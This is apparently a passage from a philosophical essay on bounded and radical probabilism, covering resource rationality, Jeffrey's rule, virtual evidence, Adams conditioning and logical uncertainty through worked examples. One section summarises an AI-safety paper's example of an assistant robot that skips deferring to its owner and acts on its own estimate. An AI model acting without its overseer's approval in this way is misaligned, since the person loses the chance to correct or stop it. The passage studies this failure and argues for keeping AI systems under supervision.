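Getting closer to the ideal takes time the agent could spend on something else. According to resource rationality, the best procedure for a bounded agent is the one with the highest expected value after subtracting the value of the resources it uses. In Thorstad's version, which Lopez-Wild quotes, rationality depends on an agent's abilities "and the cost of exercising them".

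Suppose the walker must choose between the river path and the road. Choosing the road if the path is flooded, or the path if it is dry, is worth $10 to her, and the wrong choice is worth nothing. Her evidence supports a credence in flooding of either 70% or 30%. She cannot do the calculation that would tell her which, and she considers the two equally likely. But she can imagine a morning in enough detail to tell whether the path is flooded, and the probability that it is flooded in any imagined morning equals the credence her evidence supports. She decides beforehand how many mornings to imagine, then takes the road if the path is flooded in most of them and the path if it is dry in most of them.

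The better route has an expected value of $7 and the worse route $3. If she chooses by coin toss without imagining any mornings, she can expect $5.

| Mornings imagined | Chance of picking the better route | Expected value | After a cost of 10 cents each | After a cost of 20 cents each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 1 | 70% | $5.80 | $5.70 | $5.60 |
| 3 | 78.4% | $6.14 | $5.84 | $5.54 |
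| 5 | 83.7% | $6.35 | $5.85 | $5.35 |
| 7 | 87.4% | $6.50 | $5.80 | $5.10 |

She should imagine five mornings if each costs 10 cents, but only one if each costs 20 cents. An even number is wasteful because a tie would leave her tossing a coin, so the extra morning gains her nothing.

After she imagines five mornings, her credence in a flood will typically be about 20 percentage points from the correct figure. Reducing that error to one point would take about 2,100 imagined mornings and cost $210, but it would improve her decision by at most 65 cents. So under resource rationality, it can be rational to stop far from the ideal credence, even when the agent knows how to get closer.

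The example makes the choice of procedure look easy because the walker already knows the cost of each simulation and how reliable it is. A real agent would have to estimate both, which also takes thought. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) say there can be no general theory of how best to spend, say, ten hours on a particular computer on any given problem. Their own standard is for agents who face a long series of decisions. Roughly, such an agent must keep testing every strategy on its list whose predicted reward is higher than the agent expects to get, and follow those that achieve it. The walker can learn this way how many mornings to imagine, but she has no assurance of getting the number right today.

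### When even a rough answer is hard

A bounded agent may accept an approximate answer if its accuracy is guaranteed. In 1993 Dagum and Luby proved that finding such an answer is also NP-hard in general. The host's puzzle can illustrate why.

Suppose a caretaker tosses a coin in a back room. If it lands heads, he draws a guest list at random and switches on a lamp if the list satisfies every rule. If it lands tails, he tosses 37 more coins and switches on the lamp only if they all land heads, which has a chance of about one in 137 billion. If the host sees the lamp come on, how confident should she be that the first coin landed heads?

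If no acceptable list exists, her credence in heads should be 0, because the lamp would have stayed off after heads. If even one list works, the lamp is at least 128 times as likely to come on after heads as after tails, so her credence should be above 99%. An estimate within 40 percentage points of the right answer would tell her whether any list works, and so whether the party is possible. A fast method for making such estimates would also solve the puzzle quickly.

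According to *Probabilistic Inference*, a textbook section, the difficulty remains for any guaranteed error below 50 percentage points. Always answering 50% guarantees an error of no more than 50 points, and no fast method can guarantee much better than that on every network unless every problem in NP has a fast solution. Huggins explains that Dagum and Luby also ruled out fast randomized methods that are accurate with high probability, under an assumption that most complexity theorists accept.

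Sampling can also fail in the lamp example, because the host has to discard every simulation in which the lamp stays dark. If only one guest list works, she will run about two billion simulations for each one she keeps. A hundred usable draws would still be enough, but she may never get them.

Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij's *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* argues against psychologists who accept that exact Bayesian inference is too hard for a brain but say that the brain approximates it. Its example is finding the most probable explanation, which is the assignment of true or false to each hypothesis in a set that has the highest probability given the observations. Finding this assignment is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is close to the highest, or one whose probability is at least some chosen figure, such as 10%.

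Kwisthout and colleagues argue that psychologists' approximate algorithms run quickly and give good results only on some inputs, and that a theory should state which inputs those are. If the network's connections are close enough to a simple branching tree, for example, even exact inference is fast. The restriction on the inputs then makes the problem manageable without approximation.

But some restrictions make approximation easier without making the network simple. *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* (Dagum and Chavez, 1993) ties the running time of a simulation method to a measure of dependence between variables. Huggins describes a fast randomized method that Dagum and Luby gave in 1997 for networks without extreme probabilities. Each value of a variable has a highest and a lowest probability across the possible settings of the variable's parents. The method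 is fast if the largest ratio of highest to lowest does not grow too quickly with the size of the network.

The walker's network passes this test easily, because a flood has a probability of 60% given rain and 40% given no rain, a ratio of 1.5. The host's network fails. Each rule has a 100% probability of being satisfied for some guest lists and 0% for others, so the ratio can have a zero denominator and has no upper limit. Huggins concludes that inference is hard when variables are close to deterministic.

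This helps agents that deal with weather, illness and other noisy matters. Kwisthout and colleagues are still right that the guarantee depends on the restriction, but approximation widens the range of problems that meet the restriction. Approximation helps less with timetables, proofs and plans, where one thing strictly determines another and an agent may be uncertain only because it has not finished a calculation.

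### More evidence and worse beliefs

An agent who cannot reach the ideal might still try to approach it by correcting one fault at a time. Considering more evidence seems a safe first step.

Suppose the walker uses her simple network, in which the signs of rain are independent once she knows whether it rained. She starts with a 50% credence that it rained, then sees a puddle on the left of the lane, which is three times as likely if it rained as if it didn't. Her credence rises to 75%. She then sees a puddle on the right. The two puddles always appear together, so she learns nothing from the second and her credence should stay at 75%. But in her network it counts as separate evidence, so her credence rises to 90%. A third puddle of the same kind would raise it to 96%.

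Each time, she has applied Bayes' rule correctly to a true observation, yet she would have done better to stop after the first puddle. *The Bayesian Network Representation* reports the same problem in early medical diagnosis systems. High blood pressure and obesity both point to heart disease, but they often occur together, so a system that treated them as independent counted some of the evidence twice. Some studies found that diagnosis got worse as the number of recorded features increased.

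The network was at fault, and a better one would link the two puddles. But a bounded agent always leaves out some links, and following the ideal more closely in one respect can make the agent less accurate while its other faults remain.

### Remembering one thing

A severe limit on memory can make it best to ignore most of the evidence. Suppose the walker moves to a valley where the path floods either often or seldom, and she gives each possibility a credence of 50%. Her memory is so bad that she can carry only one fact from day to day, by keeping a pebble in her left pocket for "often" or her right pocket for "seldom". Each day she sees one sign, with these probabilities:

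| | Path floods often | Path floods seldom |
|---|---|---|
| Strong sign of "often" | 9% | 1% |
| Weak sign of "often" | 50% | 40% |
| Weak sign of "seldom" | 40% | 50% |
| Strong sign of "seldom" | 1% | 9% |

With a perfect memory, she could condition on every sign and would eventually become almost certain of the truth. With the pebble, she might try to use all the evidence by moving it each day to the pocket that the latest sign favours. The pebble then records only that day's sign, and it is in the correct pocket 59% of the time.

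She does much better if she moves the pebble only on strong signs, which means ignoring the sign on nine days out of ten. In either valley, nine out of ten strong signs point the right way, so in the long run the pebble is in the correct pocket 90% of the time.

No rule that treats every day alike can beat 90%. In the long run, the odds that the pebble is in the left pocket equal the daily chance of moving it from right to left divided by the daily chance of moving it back. No sign is more than nine times as likely in one valley as in the other, so each of these chances can differ between the valleys by a factor of at most 9, and the odds by a factor of at most 81. Odds of 9 to 1 in the valley that floods often and 1 to 9 in the other reach that limit and make her right 90% of the time in both. Since she considers the valleys equally likely, no other way of dividing the errors between them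 gives a lower average.

It's hard to call her day-to-day updates approximately Bayesian. With the pebble in her left pocket, she should be 90% confident that the path floods often. If she then sees a strong sign that the path seldom floods, Bayes' rule would take her to 50%, but she moves the pebble and goes to 10%. After a weak sign, Bayes' rule would take her to about 92% or 88%, depending on which way the sign points, but she stays at 90%.

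*Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* calls the idea that the mind approximates Bayesian rationality "simply mistaken" on a reasonable understanding of approximation. In *Approximating Bayes?*, Levy (2025) considers three answers to what it could mean to approximate one computation by carrying out another, and finds problems with each.

The defender's best reply is that Bayesian reasoning still explains why the pebble rule is good. If the walker knows only which pocket holds the pebble, 90% is the credence she gets by conditioning on that fact. An engineer designing the most accurate one-pebble memory for her would also compare the rules by expected accuracy and choose this one.

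This reply keeps Bayesian reasoning as a way to evaluate procedures but drops the claim that a good procedure must resemble Bayes' rule from day to day. Someone who saw the walker ignore nine signs in ten, then reverse her opinion on the tenth, would need to know how much she could remember before concluding that she was reasoning badly.

### Rough credences and no credences

Defenders can also point out that a bounded agent has to use some method, and that rough credences may be much better than none. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) make this kind of argument in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They consider a robot that assists a person without knowing exactly what she wants. The robot can act at once, do nothing, or defer to her, in which case she can let it go ahead or switch it off. They prove that if the person sometimes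 makes mistakes, the robot will remain under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants, rather than relying on a single best guess.

Suppose the robot works for a shopkeeper and is considering a refund. It assigns a 60% probability that she values the refund at +$10 and a 40% probability that she values it at −$10. She knows which is right, but one time in ten she mistakenly approves a refund she doesn't want or blocks one she does. The expected value is $2 if the robot issues the refund at once and $5 if it defers to her, because she will usually stop a bad refund.

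Now suppose the robot keeps only the average and treats the refund as worth exactly $2 to her. Acting at once still seems worth $2. Deferring seems worth only $1.80, since she could only change the outcome by blocking a good refund by mistake, so the robot acts without asking her.

The robot can avoid this with imprecise credences. With these payoffs, deferring is the best choice whenever its credence that she wants the refund is between 10% and 90%, so a crude approximation of 45% or 75% instead of 60% would lead to the same decision.

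But the robot would defer just as readily if it had reached 60% without conditioning. The example is a good reason to keep track of uncertainty, even roughly, but it doesn't show that every change in a credence must approximate Bayes' rule.

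## Radical probabilism: rational changes of belief without Bayes' rule

An agent who approximates Bayes' rule still needs a proposition to condition on, and ordinary perception often does not supply one. Suppose a shopper looks at a piece of cloth in dim light and becomes 80% confident that it is red. She has not learned for certain that it is red, so a strict Bayesian has to identify some other proposition that she did learn for certain.

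In his imagined conversation between Jeffrey and a dogmatic probabilist, Demski works through the candidates for what she could be certain of. She very likely looked at a piece of cloth, but she can't be certain of it. She is certain that she had some experience, but that gives her no reason to prefer red. Light of a particular kind struck her retinas, but she has no detailed knowledge of it. Her rods and cones responded, but she has no direct access to their responses, because the retina sharpens contrast and colour before it sends anything to the brain. So nothing she is certain of explains the 80%.

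In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey borrows an example from Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell in which someone listens to a record of a Shakespeare reading. The listener knows that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud and considers them about equally likely. When he hears the voice, he becomes about 90% confident that it is Gielgud's. Definite features of the sound justify the change, but he can't describe them in a sentence that he fully believes, and he would not recognise such a sentence if somebody else wrote it out.

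The listener could try conditioning on everything he has just become certain of, such as that the record has started and that the sound is clear. Jeffrey replies that such a list leaves out too much. People also recognise friends' faces, handwriting and familiar foods without being able to say how, and Jeffrey doesn't consider them irrational for that.

Jeffrey called his view radical probabilism. Bradley's paper *Radical Probabilism and Bayesian Conditioning* (2005) describes it as denying both that there is an ideal, unbiased starting point for learning about the world and that only learning certainties can justify a change of belief. Huttegger begins his chapter *Radical Probabilism* with Jeffrey's summary that it can be "probabilities all the way down, to the roots".

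Jeffrey still called himself a Bayesian because he thought people should choose whatever has the highest expected utility by their own credences. But he did not require them to have a credence in every claim. Someone with a credence of 30% in one claim and 80% in another need not have a definite credence that both are true, although coherence requires any such credence to be between 10% and 30%. Such an agent does not need the billion-cell table that made exact updating so computationally demanding.

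### Jeffrey's rule

Suppose that the walker, half asleep, hears what may be rain on the roof. In the morning she is 60% confident that it rained in the hills, up from 50%. Jeffrey's rule gives her new credence in a flooded path as a weighted average of her two old conditional credences:

P_new(A) = P_old(A | B) × P_new(B) + P_old(A | not B) × P_new(not B)

That is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. On the table, she multiplies the rain row by 1.2 and the other row by 0.8:

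| | A | not A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 36% | 24% | 60% |
| not B | 16% | 24% | 40% |
| Total | 52% | 48% | 100% |

The proportions within each row stay the same, so the update is rigid. If she had become certain of rain, the second term would have been zero and the formula would have reduced to Bayes' rule. Because her credence in rain is only 60%, she can still lower it to 10% if she finds dry leaves on the doorstep. Conditioning on rain would have fixed it at 100% permanently.

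The same rule also updates credences on other questions that depend on the first. Jeffrey asks how confident the listener should be that the reader, whoever he is, loved the actress Vivien Leigh. Suppose the listener's credence is 90% if the reader is Olivier and 10% if he is Gielgud. Before the record starts, the listener's overall credence is 50%. He learns nothing new from the voice about either man's feelings, so he keeps both conditional credences, and his overall credence falls to 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10%, or 18%.

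According to Jeffrey, the rule is correct exactly when the conditional credences stay the same, and it has and needs no justification beyond coherence. Mathematicians have shown that, of all the coherent credences that keep those conditional credences fixed and give B its new value, the rule gives the ones closest to the old credences on several measures of distance. Jeffrey thought this result showed that the distance measures were good ones, and he did not offer it as a reason to follow the rule.

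He never claimed that every update should satisfy rigidity. Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, points out that rigidity can fail even when someone learns a plain fact for certain, because of how she learns it. A person who discovers a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it will probably change some other beliefs too, but not because the snake's presence supports those changes.

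An argument like the one for planning to follow Bayes' rule applies to uncertain evidence. Demski concludes that if the walker knows how she will respond to a noise on the roof, and that the noise will not make her certain of rain, she should plan a rigid update, which means following Jeffrey's rule. Skyrms showed in 1987 that following this rule is sufficient but not necessary to avoid a Dutch book over time.

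### When the order matters

Now suppose the walker looks towards the river in poor light and comes away 60% confident that the path is flooded. She applies Jeffrey's rule again, this time to the columns. The flooded column has to grow from 52% to 60%, and the other has to shrink from 48% to 40%. If she had looked at the river first and thought about the noise second, moving to 60% each time, she would have ended with different credences:

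| | B and A | B and not A | not B and A | not B and not A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Rain to 60%, then flooding to 60% | 41.5% | 20% | 18.5% | 20% |
| Flooding to 60%, then rain to 60% | 41.5% | 18.5% | 20% | 20% |

In the first order she ends at 60% for flooding and 61.5% for rain, and in the second at 61.5% for flooding and 60% for rain. With conditioning, by contrast, an agent always ends with the same credences whether she learns A and then B or B and then A.

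When the noise came first, it raised her credence in flooding to 52%, so looking at the river added only 8 points. When she looked first, the look added 10. Because the example stipulates that her credence is 60% after the look in either order, the same look counts as weaker evidence when it comes second.

Bradley thinks people who worry about order dependence have confused an experience with its effect on the mind. In his example, a teacher finds an unsigned essay and is 90% sure from the handwriting that a certain student wrote it. He then finds a message from the day before, in which the student says the essay may be a couple of days late, and his credence drops to 30%. If he had read the message first, his credence might have dropped to 10% and then risen to 30% when he saw the handwriting. The final credence is the same in both cases, but the credence he holds after each experience depends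 on which came first.

Bradley's figures are consistent if the teacher starts out 70% confident that the essay is the student's, which is odds of 7 to 3. The handwriting multiplies the odds by 27/7, and the message divides them by 21. In either order, he ends at odds of 3 to 7, or 30%.

### Virtual evidence

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed Bayesian networks, preferred to describe uncertain evidence by its strength in this way. Let E stand for whatever the walker heard in the night. She does not try to say what it was. She judges only how much more likely it was if it rained than if it did not:

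P(E | B) : P(E | not B) = 3 : 2

An agent uses virtual evidence when she updates on a likelihood ratio alone, with no proposition stating what she observed. The walker multiplies the rain row by 3 and the other row by 2, then rescales the table to add up to 100%. This gives the same 36%, 24%, 16% and 24% as before. She needs only the ratio of the likelihoods, since 60% and 40% have the same effect as 3% and 2%.

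If her look at the river also favours flooding by 3 to 2, she multiplies the first column by 3 and the second by 2, and rescales again:

| | A | not A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 42.9% | 19.0% | 61.9% |
| not B | 19.0% | 19.0% | 38.1% |
| Total | 61.9% | 38.1% | 100% |

She gets this table in either order, because it does not matter which multiplication comes first. But she has to assume that the noise bears on flooding only through the rain, and that the glimpse bears on rain only through the state of the path.

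In *From Logical Empiricism to Radical Probabilism* (1993), Jeffrey relates two ways of recording the size of a change. One divides the new probability by the old. The other divides the new odds by the old odds, and the result is called the Bayes factor. When the walker's credence in rain goes from 50% to 60%, the probability ratio is 1.2 and the Bayes factor is 1.5. The Bayes factor is easier to pass on to someone else. A neighbour who was already 90% sure of rain can't multiply her probability by 1.2, because that would give 108%, but she can multiply her odds of 9 to 1 by 1.5 and move to about 93%.

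This makes virtual evidence a practical way to combine expert opinions. In Demski's example, someone wants to know whether an ancient object came from Earth or from aliens, and her odds are 3 to 1 in favour of Earth. A metallurgist tells her that his test results had an 80% probability if the object came from Earth and 20% if it did not, which is a ratio of 4 to 1. An anthropologist judges the style half as likely on an object from Earth as on an alien one, a ratio of 1 to 2. She multiplies:

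3/1 × 4/1 × 1/2 = 6/1

Her new odds are 6 to 1 in favour of Earth, or about 86%, and she has not had to understand either expert's methods.

She has to ask the experts for likelihoods rather than their final credences, which include whatever they believed before examining the object. The experts' information must also be independent given the object's origin, and neither may repeat the evidence behind her original 3 to 1 odds. She might count the metal twice, as the walker did with her puddles, if the anthropologist had read the metallurgist's report before judging the style. Agreement between friends raises the same problem. A friend who reached the same conclusion for unrelated reasons gives her new evidence, but a friend she has just persuaded does little more than check her argument.

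### When the connections change too

Both methods change the walker's credence in rain without changing what she thinks rain would mean for the path. But people often learn about connections like this one. Someone told Bradley that a magpie with young in the nest may dive-bomb an intruder. This considerably raised his credence that a magpie would attack given that it has young, without changing his credence that it has young.

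He might try to get this result by conditioning on the claim that either the magpie has no young or it will attack. Suppose his credence was 50% that it has young and 20% that it will attack if it does. The claim rules out only the case where the magpie has young and does not attack, which had 40% of his credence. Only 10 of the remaining 60 percentage points are on cases where it has young, so his credence that it has young falls to about 17%, even though nothing he heard gave him a reason to doubt that it does.

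Bradley calls the update that he needs Adams conditioning, after the philosopher Ernest Adams. It changes a conditional credence and keeps the credence in the condition fixed. Suppose a neighbour convinces the walker that hill water reaches the path more reliably than she thought, so that her credence in flooding given rain rises from 60% to 80%. She divides the rain row in the new proportions and leaves its total at 50%. She doesn't touch the other row. In the comparison below, each list of cells starts with rain and a flooded path and follows the order of her table:

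| | What changes | What stays fixed | Resulting cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | Rain goes to 100% | Proportions within the rain row | 60%, 40%, 0%, 0% |
| Jeffrey's rule | Rain goes to 60% | Proportions within both rows | 36%, 24%, 16%, 24% |
| Adams conditioning | Flooding given rain goes to 80% | Totals of both rows, and proportions without rain | 40%, 10%, 20%, 30% |

*A Unified Characterization of Belief Revision Rules* (Dietrich, List and Bradley 2014) fits these three rules into one framework with a fourth, dual-Jeffrey revision, which also starts from new conditional probabilities. With several rules available, the agent has to decide which one suits her new information, and sometimes none does.

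Bradley gives the example of someone who may take the bus to an appointment. If she becomes more confident that the bus would make her late, she also becomes less likely to take it. Suppose she at first gives herself a 50% chance of taking the bus, with a 20% chance of being late if she does and 10% if she doesn't. She then hears that the buses are slow, and raises her credence that she will be late if she takes the bus to 60%.

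| | Takes the bus | Late if she takes it | Late overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 20% | 15% |
| Adams conditioning | 50% | 60% | 35% |
| Jeffrey's rule, with the bus at 10% | 10% | 20% | 11% |
| Both credences change | 10% | 60% | 15% |

Adams conditioning assumes that news about the bus is no evidence about whether she will take it. Jeffrey's rule can lower her credence that she will take it, but only if she ignores what she has just heard about delays. The last row is the sensible one, and she can reproduce it by applying Adams conditioning and then Jeffrey's rule, but she has to choose the 10% herself because neither rule determines it.

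The influence can also run the other way. Someone who learns that a colleague is taking the bus may infer that the colleague knows the bus is reliable, and so become less confident that it would make him late. Bradley concludes that the various forms of conditioning are tools in what Jeffrey called "the art of judgement", rather than rules of inductive logic.

Demski uses the term fluid update for a change that need not preserve rigidity and that the agent could not have predicted. The walker makes a fluid update when she thinks harder about hill water. Her credence in flooding given rain may rise or fall, and she may change her mind about what brown water under the bridge indicates. Even Lewis, who devised the Dutch book argument for Bayes' rule, allowed such changes. Vovk quotes him as saying that "we should sometimes respond to conceptual discoveries by revising our beliefs".

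In more ordinary cases, people doubt their own reasoning. An accountant finishes a long sum and is 99% sure of the total, then remembers that about one in ten of her long sums has contained an error. She lowers her credence to 90%, though she has not found an error in this sum or observed anything new. A strict Bayesian can say that she already knew her record and should have started at 90%. That is a fair criticism of her initial credence, but it gives her no reason to keep it.

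Corrections for calibration are similar. A forecaster is well calibrated if events he gives a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time. If he finds that they have happened 90% of the time, he has a reason to raise today's 80%, even if he can't say what he has been underrating. He could condition on his record, but only if he already had credences about how far his forecasts err. Most forecasters adjust the figure without conditioning.

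### What an agent should expect of her own changes

A radical probabilist can still criticise a way of changing one's mind. Demski proposes that an agent should follow Bayes' rule on average. Suppose the walker will find out by Tuesday whether it rained, and may also do some thinking in the meantime. Her present credence in flooding given rain should then equal the credence she expects to have on Tuesday if it rained:

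expected value of P_Tuesday(A), given B = P_Monday(A | B)

Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to settle on 50% or 70% after learning of rain. The average is 60%, which matches her conditional credence on Monday. She doesn't plan to follow Bayes' rule and will certainly depart from it on Tuesday, but she has no reason to change anything now.

Suppose instead that she considers 50% three times as likely as 70%. The average is then 55%, and a bookmaker can exploit the gap without knowing which credence she will adopt. On Monday he sells her the large ticket, which pays $1 if the path is flooded, for 60 cents. He also pays her 55 cents for a promise to give him, on Tuesday, one cent for each percentage point of her credence in flooding. He agrees to cancel both deals if it did not rain, and she considers both fair.

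If it rained and she settles on 50%, he buys back the ticket for 50 cents and collects 50 cents on the promise. If she settles on 70%, he pays 70 cents and collects 70. Either way he keeps the 5 cents he gained on Monday, and if the night was dry he loses nothing. She can avoid this by lowering her Monday credence in flooding given rain to 55%, or by finding a reason to change her expectation of where she will settle.

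This argument avoids the flaw in the original Dutch book over time because it relies only on an expectation that the walker already has. Demski is somewhat cautious about the principle because a formal version may need further conditions, such as a nonzero credence in the evidence. A related requirement, the martingale property, applies to the walker's expected credence before she takes the weather into account.

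The principle constrains her expectations but doesn't determine any particular change. If her credence moves to 5% on Tuesday, that alone doesn't show that she broke the principle, since she may have thought 5% unlikely but possible. An agent can also satisfy the principle while changing her mind forever, so Demski separately requires that credences eventually settle down.

### Conditioning on the signal

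A strict Bayesian can accept that the walker is unsure about the rain and still say that she was sure of something. In Pearl's example, a householder's neighbour phones to say that her burglar alarm is sounding. The householder can't be certain about the alarm, since the neighbour may be mistaken, but she can be certain of the phone call. If she knows how likely the call was with the alarm sounding and without it, she can condition on the call and needs no new rule.

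The walker could do the same with a sensor on her roof. Suppose it reports rain after 60% of wet nights and 40% of dry ones, and that its errors don't depend on the path. If she conditions on the report, her credences become 36%, 24%, 16% and 24%, as they did under Jeffrey's rule. When an instrument's error rates are known, the strict Bayesian's method is at least as good as Jeffrey's rule, and it also explains the figure of 60%, which Jeffrey's rule takes as given.

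A defender of Jeffrey could reply that the nervous system has no sharp line between a signal and the observation of it. The optic nerve is noisy and the brain keeps processing its signals, so something certain at one stage would be only probable at the next. This may describe brains well, but a machine has to receive its input in some definite form, and its designer can choose to treat that input as certain. Demski admits that he has not seen Jeffrey explain how a system could do without such a boundary.

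The strict Bayesian has a harder time explaining where the likelihoods come from. Before the record started, the listener who recognises Gielgud would have needed a credence that he would hear precisely this sound if the reader was Gielgud, and another if it was Olivier. He had neither, and he can't describe the sound even now. He could afterwards name the signal "the sound that made me 90% sure" and give it a ratio of 9 to 1. The change would then satisfy Bayes' rule, but he would have worked out the ratio from his new credence, so he could not have used it to reach that credence.

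Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, applies a similar point to evidence that people can state fully. Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a coin, and a gambler has bet that all three will land heads. The gambler then learns that at least one of Al's and Betty's coins landed heads. If she learns this from a sign saying only that the two coins did not both land tails, her credence that she will win should be 1/6, as Bayes' rule says.

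Now suppose she sees the left-hand coin of the two land heads but can't tell whose it is. She has again learned that Al's coin or Betty's landed heads. But the right-hand coin and Cleo's each still have an even chance of heads, so her credence should be 1/4. Her credence that Al's and Betty's coins both landed heads, given that at least one did, has risen from 1/3 to 1/2, so the update is not rigid.

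The strict Bayesian has a good answer to this case. The gambler also learned that the left-hand coin landed heads, and if she conditions on that fuller proposition, she gets 1/4. Yablo replies that adding the circumstances to the evidence is not definitively wrong, but that one can almost always invent such an addition after the fact, and that an invented one doesn't help a person decide what to believe.

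His next variation supports his position better. A curtain closes and opens again, and the gambler gets two brief views of a coin showing heads. From the look of the coins and the time between the views, she judges it 50% likely that she saw two different coins. If she did, both landed heads. If she saw the same coin twice, the other coin still has an even chance of being heads. Her credence in two heads is therefore 75%, and her credence that she will win the bet is 3/8. The 50% comes from a judgement about how the coins looked, and she can't turn that into a proposition with known likelihoods, just as the listener can't with Gielgud's voice.

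So the strict Bayesian can describe almost any of these changes as conditioning on a signal, and can recommend conditioning when an agent already has the likelihoods. The accountant who lowers her credence to 90% is harder to describe this way because she received no outside signal. Remembering her record could count as a signal, but she would then need a prior estimate of how likely she was to have each of her thoughts.

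### Advice without a formula

Zynda (2006), in *Radical Probabilism Revisited*, identifies two main challenges to Jeffrey's view. One is that it seems inconsistent to call probabilities subjective while calling some probability judgements better than others. The other is that decision theory, as Jeffrey understands it, gives no guidance on what anyone should do. Zynda argues that Jeffrey can meet both challenges.

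Strict updating also leaves the agent to supply her starting credences, and it takes her observations as given. Critics can reasonably ask Jeffrey where the walker's 60% came from, but they can also ask a strict Bayesian why the walker was entitled to treat rain as certain.

Jeffrey's conditions do have a practical use, because they supply a check that the requirement of coherence alone does not. Before the walker applies his rule to the noise on the roof, she should ask whether it gave her any evidence about flooding beyond its evidence about whether it rained. If she half heard a downpour, she has some reason to think that any rain was heavy, and her credence in flooding given rain should rise as well. She can then replace "it rained" with "it rained heavily" and "it rained lightly", and check whether the noise gave her any further evidence about flooding in either case.

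But none of this determines how far she should shift her credence when she hears the noise, or what she should conclude when she thinks harder about hill water. Demski compares a radical probabilist's credence to a small particle in a fluid. Jeffrey describes how the particle may move but says little about the fluid that pushes it. A person can rely on her trained sense of voices and weather to decide how far to shift. Someone designing a machine has to supply a substitute for that sense, so for the designer this is a real gap in the theory.

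### A rule that fits every change

Splitting rain into heavy and light makes Jeffrey's rule more accurate, but the same move can take away its content. For a partition with any number of members, B₁, B₂ and so on, the rule is:

P_new(A) = Σᵢ P_old(A | Bᵢ) × P_new(Bᵢ)

Suppose the walker uses all four cells of her table as the partition. She wakes up and, for no reason, changes her credences from 30%, 20%, 20% and 30% to 5%, 70%, 20% and 5%. Her credence in flooding given rain falls from 60% to about 7%. But each cell already specifies whether it rained and whether the path flooded, so her credences within each cell stay the same. For example, her credence in flooding given "rain and a flooded path" is 100% both before and after the change. Rigidity therefore holds in every cell, and she has obeyed Jeffrey's rule. Virtual evidence is no stricter, since she can choose a likelihood for each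 cell that produces the same result. Both methods allow any change except raising a cell's credence from zero.

Jeffrey recognized this. He wrote that his rule can always be applied to a finite set of possibilities in a purely formal sense, and that to use the finest partition is "to start over from scratch". The rule is useful to a person only when the partition is coarser, as it is with Olivier and Gielgud. The listener changes his credences about which of the two is reading, then uses the rule to update his beliefs about Vivien Leigh and anything else that depends on who the reader is.

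Strict updating similarly rules out very little, because Vovk's theorem implies that hidden evidence could account for almost any record of forecasts. We can't use either rule to show that the walker's 5% and 70% were unreasonable unless something else limits the hidden evidence or the partition.

Jeffrey's rule depends on the agent's own judgement that her conditional credences should stay the same. Suppose she has credences about 30 yes-or-no questions, one of which is whether it is raining, and she hears a noise. If she judges that the noise bears on the other 29 questions only through the rain, she supplies a new credence for rain and the rule determines the rest. If she makes no such judgement and uses the finest partition, she has to supply a new credence for each of the roughly one billion combinations of answers herself.

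## Logical induction: learning from computation as well as observation

Jeffrey left each agent to judge how far her credences should move, and she has the least to guide that judgment when she has only been thinking. The clearest cases come from mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. If the output depends on a coin toss that we didn't see, we have to look at the coin. But if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, we already have all the information we need and just haven't done the calculation. Uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows is called logical uncertainty, and an agent can reduce it without observing anything.

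### Why the axioms leave nothing to calculate

Suppose a student hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of pi and gives a credence of 10% to its being a 7. That credence already violates the probability axioms. In standard logic, a mathematical truth follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a coherent agent must be as certain of the digit's true value as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. On the strict view, when the student finishes the calculation and moves to 0% or 100%, she is only correcting a mistake.

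Scientists learn in this way too. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way Newton's theory couldn't explain when Einstein showed that general relativity entails the shift. Physicists took his result as strong support for the theory. But they were already certain of the shift, so conditioning on it could not have changed any of their credences. They had learned only that the theory entails it, which a logically omniscient physicist would have known as soon as she understood the theory.

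Daniel Garber proposed in 1983 that an agent could treat "the theory entails the shift" as a separate claim, assign it a credence, and condition on it. His proposal handles the Mercury case, but it still requires the agent to be certain of every logical truth she can build with "and", "or" and "not" from the sentences she is considering. In *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Skipper and Bjerring repeat Ellery Eells's objection that even a small set of sentences yields truths far too complicated for anyone to recognise.

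### Letting an agent be unsure of logic

Ian Hacking, who in 1967 pointed out the missing assumption behind Bayes' rule, also saw a way to weaken coherence. A Dutch book loses the agent money in every possibility, so the argument depends on which possibilities count. Bayesians normally count those that logic allows, but Hacking instead counted those the agent hasn't yet ruled out, which he called personally possible. A bookmaker who has worked out the digit of pi can still take the student's money, but he can't show that she loses in every possibility she hasn't ruled out.

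*Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) extends the idea to the accuracy argument and to changes of belief. In its example, someone has credences in three sentences, A, B and C, but hasn't noticed that C is the sentence "A or B". All eight combinations of truth and falsity are personally possible for her, so any credences are allowed, even a higher credence in A than in C. Once she notices that C is "A or B", she can rule out four of the eight combinations. Her credence in C must then be at least as high as each of her credences in A and B, and no higher than their sum.

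Now she starts a proof that will tell her whether A and B can both be true. Suppose that her credences are 25% in A, 67% in B and 75% in C, which fit the first row of this table, and that the proof rules out the first column:

| | Both true | Only A | Only B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the proof | 2/12 | 1/12 | 6/12 | 3/12 |
| After the proof | 0 | 1/10 | 6/10 | 3/10 |

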